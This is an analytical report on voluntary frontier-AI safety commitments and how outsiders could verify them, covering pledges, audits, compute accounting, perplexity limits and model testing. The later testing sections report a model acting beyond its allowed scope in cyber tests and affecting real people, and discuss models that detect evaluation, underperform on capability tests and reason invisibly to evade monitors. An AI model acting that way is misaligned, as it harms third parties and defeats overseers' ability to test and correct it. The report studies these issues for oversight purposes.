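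Even with deadlines, the list doesn't specify the auditor's access or method, when the auditor must finish, or whether anyone will publish the findings. One company might pay an accounting firm to read its written policies for two days. Another might let specialists run their own tests for three months, question staff and examine computer logs. Both would have hired an external auditor by 31 December. It is harder to say how much even a well-equipped auditor could find out.

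The company also hires the auditor, whereas officials choose the assessor under Singapore's amended haze law. Unless the six companies agree on a common method, as FATF's members did, a clean audit at one may mean something quite different from a clean audit at another.

### A flexible start, or self-policing?

Supporters see the accord as a first step that companies can improve without waiting for Congress. Londono (2026) largely agrees in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord allows that lawmakers may later turn its measures into law, and it commits the companies to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve.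 Export-control groups revise their lists without ratification for much the same reason.

Critics say the companies are policing themselves with nobody to enforce the rules. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an institute for internet research, is quoted in the same article. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the risks. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is still unknown whether a company would face any consequences for missing one of the December deadlines.

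The deadlines are some evidence for the supporters' case. The companies and the administration turned undated promises into dated ones in about nine weeks, and legislation would probably have taken longer. But every deadline so far is for setting something up. The supporters' case would be much stronger if the next deadlines were for completing audits and publishing results, and weaker if those subjects never came up.

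### The Paris Call and "where appropriate"

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Reports disagree about how many governments and companies signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and noted that the statement was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine of each:

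- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with Synthesia, Hugging Face, Domyn, Cohere and Black Forest Labs

The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain to the Canadian one but omits Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or xAI. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and this one. The text has no penalties, and the Dutch government classifies it as a diplomatic statement.

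In the Canadian version, the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification" to that list, but developers' duty to accept outside evaluation is weak. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

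The Seoul deadline was easier to check than the promise about evaluation. If a company had published no safety framework by the French summit, anyone could have said that it broke its promise. But if a company turns away every evaluator in 2027, it can reply that evaluation wasn't appropriate, was out of proportion to the risk, or didn't fit its existing practices. An outsider would have to disprove all three claims using information that the company holds. The ASEAN treaty has the same weakness, since its zero-burning policy allows some burning.

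A more ambitious part of the Paris text commits developers to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use before public release. A company could demonstrate this by stopping a running model in front of an observer, but the text doesn't require it to. The duty covers only operations "within their control", which seems to exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded and run.

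The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format. This could eventually let outsiders compare companies, which the 2023 reports don't guarantee. However, the text sets no date for publication and doesn't specify who decides which findings are sensitive. Another clause promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but it requires nothing where a government has no such standards.

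CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The declaration indeed sets no deadlines and no shared limit on risk, so a company can build whatever model its own framework permits.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text is also the vaguest. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that had run confidential talks with them, published ten principles. One is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", which isn't a promise. Others are that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".

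It is unclear who has promised anything. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and "other major technology companies" as participants, but does not list signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes several of the same firms as signatories. Meta and xAI aren't among the companies named, but this doesn't show whether they declined. The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

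The notes under each principle are more specific. One says people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). If an AI system refused someone treatment, that person could test this by trying to appeal. But the hospital, which hasn't endorsed the principles, would normally run the appeals process. Thesis9 points out that no body checks whether companies live up to the principles, though campaigners can quote them back at a company later. Quoting them works best when the wording is specific enough for a company's conduct to contradict it.

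### Clause by clause

| Clause | What must the promiser do, and by when? | What trace does it leave? | Who else can see it? | Who declares the result? | Does anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023: public reports | Publish a report for each significant new release in scope | The report | Anyone | No official judge | Yes, the report is public |
| White House 2023: red-teaming | Test major releases with outside experts | Test records | The testers | No official judge | As much as the company puts in its report |
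| Seoul: safety framework | Publish one by the French summit | The framework | Anyone | No official judge | Yes, the framework is public |
| Seoul: intolerable risk | Don't develop or deploy a model above the company's own thresholds | Test results and internal decisions | Evaluators and governments, if the company shares them | The company | As much as the company discloses |
| September accord: auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | A contract | The auditor | No official judge | Not required |
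| September accord: roadmap | Announce one by 31 December 2026 | The announcement | Anyone | No official judge | Yes, the company announces it |
| Paris Call: evaluation | Support it "where appropriate"; no date | Access and test results | The evaluators, if there are any | The company decides when it is appropriate | Non-sensitive findings; no date |
| Paris Call: shutdown | Have a way to shut models down; no date | Software and procedures | Nobody, unless the company shows them | No official judge | Not required |
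| Dumfries House: "safe, honest, and transparent by design" | No particular act or date | None specified | Unclear | No official judge | Not required |

A few more words would make the Paris clause on evaluation much easier to check. Suppose the companies had promised to let an outside evaluator test each new frontier model before release, and to publish the evaluator's summary within 60 days. Outsiders could then check whether each release had a summary, and if one was still missing after 60 days, they would know the company had broken its promise. A published summary wouldn't prove that the test was any good, because a company could still pick a friendly evaluator or limit what the evaluator saw.

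## Have AI companies kept their earlier promises?

AI companies have kept many of their promises to publish documents, but outsiders can't check most of their other promises. Ten of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

Commitments can also fail without a missed deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published policies that included promises to pause dangerous work, then weakened those promises before anyone had shown that a pause was due. For many of the 2023 White House commitments, such as protecting models from theft, the public has too little evidence to tell whether companies kept them.

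### What companies could show for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check of those commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored sixteen companies: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used the wording of the text to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the two indicators for the commitment on outside reports of flaws were whether a company offers bounties or prizes for reporting weaknesses in its AI and whether its existing bounty programme covers AI systems.

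Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They agreed on 363 pairs, about 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording that made it unclear what a company had promised.

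The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | What to know about the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and they got the points anyway |
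| Report publicly on models | 64% | This is the only commitment that required companies to publish anything |
| Research risks to society | 55% | The researchers had to decide what counts as protecting children |
| Share information | 53% | All sixteen got a point for joining the same US government consortium |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every listed risk |
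| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% | The figure depends on how Palantir scored |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The average score for securing them is 17 percent in the study's abstract, with eleven companies at zero, but 23 percent in its detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir has a zero in one place and full marks in the other. Either average is the lowest of the eight commitments.

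A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company that locks its weights in a guarded system and one that leaves them on a shared server both score zero if neither publishes anything about its security. The first company has a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief.

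A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise, because it rests on the company's own account and nobody inspected its servers. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

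Zeros for public reporting are stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the companies had promised to publish. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others could say that their models fell outside the commitments, and a few hardly develop models at all. But in September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own previous best, so a company can't avoid reporting just because a rival has a better model.

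The study also can't show that the pledges changed what companies did. It scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024, with no scores from before the first pledges in July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that hadn't made any. The original seven companies averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The original seven may resemble Ashby, the invented town that met its pollution limit without changing anything.

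Companies' own assessments don't supply the missing evidence. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws but didn't specify whether its bounty programme covered AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point. They recommend that future commitments define what evidence is sufficient and require companies to report, for example after six months, what they did to meet each one.

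It can even be hard to tell which promises a company still accepts. In early 2025 Anthropic removed its White House commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Removing the page broke none of the eight commitments, but anyone who relied on the website would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had abandoned them.

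### Ten frameworks from sixteen companies

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was much easier to check. By the French summit in February 2025, nine of the sixteen original signatories had published one, and xAI had released a draft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists the companies with published policies as of December 2025. It includes ten of the original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It does not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

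Writing such a document takes a large company little effort, so in the inequality g ≤ q × L, the gain from not writing it (g) was small. The chance of being caught (q) was close to one. Six companies still missed the deadline, probably because the loss from being caught (L) was even smaller than the gain. Some of the six may also have decided that they weren't building frontier models, but they could have said so publicly.

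Publishing a framework also didn't guarantee that it contained what the company had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded all sixteen signatories just after the summit, found that ten had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which hadn't. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades reflect the group's view of how good the policies were, so an F doesn't necessarily mean that a company published nothing.

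Each framework was supposed to include the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, and METR's comparison can be used to check this narrower promise. By December 2025, only six of the ten signatories with a policy had set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had set conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had set neither kind. Outsiders can identify such a failure by reading a company's framework, even when the company has met the deadline.

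### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a report on its safety tests. It released a short report in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

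The accusation rested on two transparency clauses, one about how companies were carrying out the commitments and the other about outsiders' role in assessing risks. Google had first told critics that the release was experimental and promised a report once the model became generally available. In response to the letter, it said that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, checked its models for safety.

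Google's critics had the better argument about the "experimental" label. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House text exempts a model because its maker calls it experimental, and people could use Google's model for weeks before they could read a report on its tests. But neither text sets a date for the report, so Google could publish it after release and still claim to have kept its word. If the companies had promised a report "on or before the day of public release", comparing the release and publication dates would have shown whether Google kept the promise.

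### What the 2026 grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than whether companies kept their promises. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, though not every reviewer graded every area.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Published its own framework? |
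|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These views matter most for the letter grades, which depend on judgement. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute published only the average of their grades.

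The grades also measure more than whether companies kept their promises, so a company could lose marks without breaking any. One indicator tracks the Seoul commitments directly, but another records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and a third records whether it answered the institute's own survey. Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all lack a framework, but only Mistral and Z.ai are in breach of the Seoul commitments, because DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed them.

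Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published a framework, which the Seoul text required of developers of both open and closed models.

The index has the same limitation as the White House study. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A good grade therefore partly reflects openness and doesn't establish that a company's models are safe.

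### How four promises to pause changed

The index's most important finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Outsiders can check this change in what the policies require by comparing versions. The wording supports the finding, though more clearly for some companies than for others. The finding does not show that any of the four carried on when its old policy required it to stop.

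Meta's change is the easiest to see. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the company's earlier policy, under which Meta would "stop development" if a model reached the critical level of risk and the company couldn't reduce that risk. Meta replaced the policy in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the new one, one of two senior officials can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The new policy still defines a critical level, at which continuing development could itself contribute to a catastrophe, but the summary doesn't list stopping among the officials' options.

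Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Its 2026 policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take alone from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, and replaces some firm commitments with public goals. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by comparing the risks of its models with those of competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. One of the index's reviewers described the result as a move from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one that depends on competitors.

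OpenAI weakened its promise without removing it. Its 2023 policy barred the release of any model that it still rated high-risk after adding safeguards, and barred further development of any that it still rated critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must still sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing a model with high-risk capabilities, and must do so during development if the capabilities are critical. But it may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models, if three conditions hold:

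- The overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it explains why.

METR still counted this version as having conditions for halting both development and deployment. This is consistent with the index, because a policy can contain both a stopping rule and an exception to it.

Google's promise was loose from the start, because its 2024 policy said that if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready, Google could adopt additional protocols instead of pausing deployment or development. By February 2025, Google had added that its adoption of the policy "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Under the April 2026 version, Google releases a model only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable, but the policy doesn't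 specify which body has the final say. One reviewer concluded that Google had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further, saying in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies as written are less permissive than that. OpenAI's exception, for instance, applies only if overall risk doesn't rise. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and an outsider would have trouble challenging it.

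### Is it pointless to pause alone?

The companies' main reason for these changes is competition. Google argued in its 2025 policy that some safeguards lose much of their value to society if only one company adopts them. Anthropic, in its own policy, likewise weighs the risk its models add against a risk it regards as unavoidable because of its competitors.

The argument from competition is much weaker for accidents than for misuse, even though a paused company's rivals might speed up to take its customers. Suppose a terrorist needs help from one capable model, and four companies offer equally helpful ones. If only one company withdraws its model, that achieves little, because the terrorist can use another. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that each company's model has a separate 5 percent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then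 about 18.5 percent. If one company stops, it falls to about 14.3 percent, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

It also lets every company wait for the others. The index's reviewers complained that developers no longer had to apply their policies strictly when competitors didn't do the same. If four companies all adopt such a rule, each can continue without breaking its policy by citing the other three.

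By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each offer depended on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to stop first, and their proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The companies had therefore replaced promises that each could have kept alone with offers that depended on an agreement nobody had yet made.

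Outsiders probably couldn't call the rewriting a breach of the Seoul commitments. The text allows publicly explained changes and lets companies define their thresholds partly by "other relevant risk factors". A company could argue that its competitors' conduct is one of those factors. Critics could reply that a threshold that changes whenever a rival misbehaves isn't much of a limit, and the text doesn't settle the dispute.

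Some of the new policies are easier to check than the old ones in other respects. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Outsiders can see whether the reports appear on time, and METR has reviewed one in detail. But the yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. Anthropic has added these checkable commitments while weakening the promise that would have constrained it the most.

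Until one of its models comes close to the threshold, a company gives up almost nothing by keeping a promise to pause. The companies' record of keeping these promises since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that they would have paused. In the inequality, g stays near zero for years and then jumps, because stopping could mean giving up a model that cost billions of dollars and letting rivals get ahead. A company that can rewrite its policy at that point can avoid both pausing and breaking its promise. It would have to do one or the other if it had promised six months' notice before loosening any threshold and had agreed that the old threshold would still apply to every model already in training.

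## What could an outsider verify about frontier AI development?

An outsider with access to an AI company's data centres could measure its computing power fairly well and would probably notice a large training run at an undeclared site. It is much harder to establish what the resulting model can do, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and whether the company's safety controls work. A promise to pause when a model becomes dangerous depends on these harder questions, and most of the evidence of danger is inside the company.

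| What to verify | Trace | Who could see it, and how | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Policies, reports and their dates | Anyone, online | Errors, and results the company left out |
| Computing hardware | Chips, buildings, electricity use | Satellite and power companies from outside; inspectors by visiting | What the chips are doing |
| Training runs | Logs, training data, saved copies of the model | Staff, and inspectors whom the company lets into its systems | Better training methods, or a run under a false label |
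| Model behaviour | Answers and actions in tests | Any customer after release; invited testers before it | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that changes during a test |
| Internal safety controls | Monitoring records and staff procedures | Staff, and evaluators with similar access | Failures the evaluator never sees |
| Incidents | Harm to victims, and records of what the model did | Victims, and anyone with the records | Incidents that nobody notices or searches for |

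Checking even a published document may require inside access. METR (2026) used some non-public material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reader with only the published text would have had trouble finding that error.

### How many chips a large model needs

To train a language model, a company feeds it text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The training program adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the program works out the adjustment. This gives a rough formula:

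training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta published figures close to these in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, the run takes 9 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or a little over a million chip-days. A company could finish it in 100 days with about 10,400 chips.

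That many chips are hard to hide. If each one draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and cooling, together they use about 15 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes, day and night for more than three months. The local power company's meters would record this, and an inspector could compare the readings with the number of chips the developer had declared. Few companies make such chips, so their sales records offer another check.

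A company could try to avoid notice by using fewer chips, but with 1,000 it would need almost three years to train the model, which would probably be out of date before it was finished. It could also divide all 10,400 chips among ten buildings, each using only about 1.5 megawatts, but the buildings would have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the training run, and the company would still have to buy the chips from someone.

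Hiding the run is easier inside a large data centre that the company has declared. If the site has 200,000 chips, the run needs only about 5 percent of them. An inspector with a power meter can tell that the chips are in use, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

### What the chip count misses

Even an accurate count of training operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If a new method halves the operations needed, the company can train an equally capable model with 5,200 chips in 100 days. It could also use the original 10,400 chips for the same time and get a better model, but the inspector would count the same number of operations as before.

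The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a second stage of training, after pretraining, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that scored well. Much of the computing in this stage goes into generating the attempts, which looks much like serving customers. A rule that counted only pretraining would let a company do as much reinforcement learning as it liked.

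Finally, a company can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ for this model. At the same rate as before, one chip would produce a 1,000-token answer in about two seconds and 100,000 tokens of reasoning in 200 seconds. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the short one gets wrong, but the training count is the same for both.

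### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who wants to check a training run, and not only count chips, needs evidence of what the chips computed. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The company would also keep a record of its data and settings. An inspector could later choose two snapshots, rerun the training between them and see whether the result matched the later one. The check works only on runs whose chips the inspector knows about, so it still depends on the chip count.

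Such a check would expose a company's most valuable secrets if inspectors could copy the data or the model, and much of the research therefore concerns ways to verify a run without revealing those secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Combining several would help because a company that tampered with the chips would still have to get past the monitoring devices and keep its staff quiet.

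Baker and his co-authors acknowledge that much of this verification technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against determined attempts to defeat it. Inspectors could visit a site, count its chips and read its meters with ordinary tools. Whistleblower protection needs no new hardware either, though it helps only if someone who knows about a breach decides to report it. An agreement that required proof of what every chip had computed would have to wait until the technology to provide it was developed.

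### A dispute over what to measure

If computing is a poor guide to capability, an agreement could limit some property of the model instead. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by this measure.

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If every correct token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens; if each had a probability of one in two, it is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

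OpenAI tested its models on its internal source code, and GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone.

The proposal solves one of the chip count's problems, which is that it misses improvements from better training methods. If a company finds a method that halves the computing it needs and uses the savings to improve its model, the loss falls even though the number of chips stays the same. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a better basis than computing for this reason, but is not sure it is the right one.

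Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that a limit on it would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Such a limit would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

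OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that the company's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from work done after pretraining. Lorica (2026) gives a clearer example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability.

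Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open models generally, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap didn't cover.

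Cheating on a perplexity limit is unusual because a company would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, however capable it was otherwise. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a company could find subtler ones.

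To catch cheating, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the company's training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had suppressed. They also point out that what counts as cheating may be unclear, because a company might switch to a different training objective for good scientific reasons and end up with a model that has worse perplexity but is equally capable.

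Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens in different ways. A model that splits a word into four tokens has a different prediction task from one that splits it into two. Measuring loss per character would remove part of the problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a common test text. For now, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurement, because the test text is private. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement.

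A limit also wouldn't stop companies from discovering better training methods and saving them for later. Larsen and colleagues raise this problem, as does Kaplan, according to Lorica. If the limit were lifted or one company broke it, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because a delay is useful even if progress is faster afterwards. They would prefer to restrict the discovery of new pretraining methods as well.

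Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Both want companies to slow down while oversight catches up, and Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. Kaplan makes a strong case against using perplexity as the only limit, but a weaker one against using it alongside other measurements, as Pachocki proposed. However, Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether a company had crossed the limit. Without an outside judge, each company would report its own score and would benefit from looking less capable.

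### Testing how a model behaves

Testers don't need to find a proxy, because they can give the model tasks and watch what it does. They need far less access than a chip inspector does. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but testers need the company's invitation to test one before release.

Outside tests have produced results unwelcome to the developer. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on its cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

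Testers can easily find a behaviour that appears in a fifth of runs, but rarer behaviours take many more attempts. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a tester who tries 43 times has about a 96 percent chance of missing it. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 percent. At one in 1,000, a model that handles millions of requests a day would show the behaviour thousands of times a day.

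This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false. Newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being evaluated. More runs of the same test can't settle this, because the models would do well in either case.

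A model may also score below its actual ability on a test of dangerous abilities. A low score therefore shows only that the testers didn't find an ability, not that the model lacks it. If a company promises to pause when a model reaches a certain score, a model with the dangerous ability may never trigger the pause.

Reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer can reveal more about them. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that frontier models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. This affects more than testing before release, because overseers also need to monitor models in use and investigate incidents afterwards, as AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains.

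### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If tests can't show that a model is safe, the case for using it has to rest partly on the company's controls, such as systems that monitor the model and block dangerous actions. Only someone with an insider's access can check whether these controls work. The six companies that signed the September accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available guide to what those auditors might find.

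Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. It argues, among other things, that its models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if the models misbehaved. It also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

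METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, without inspecting Anthropic's systems, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion.

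METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models, so this kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

METR could not confidently rule out misalignment, and considered the evidence in the report far from adequate for doing so. It also was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore tell readers that the public version gave too favourable an impression, but readers couldn't judge the withheld examples.

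Anthropic then gave METR much more access, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR had this access at Anthropic's invitation, whereas OSCE members have a right to inspect that the host can't refuse. Anthropic said evaluators should be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. It also said it couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

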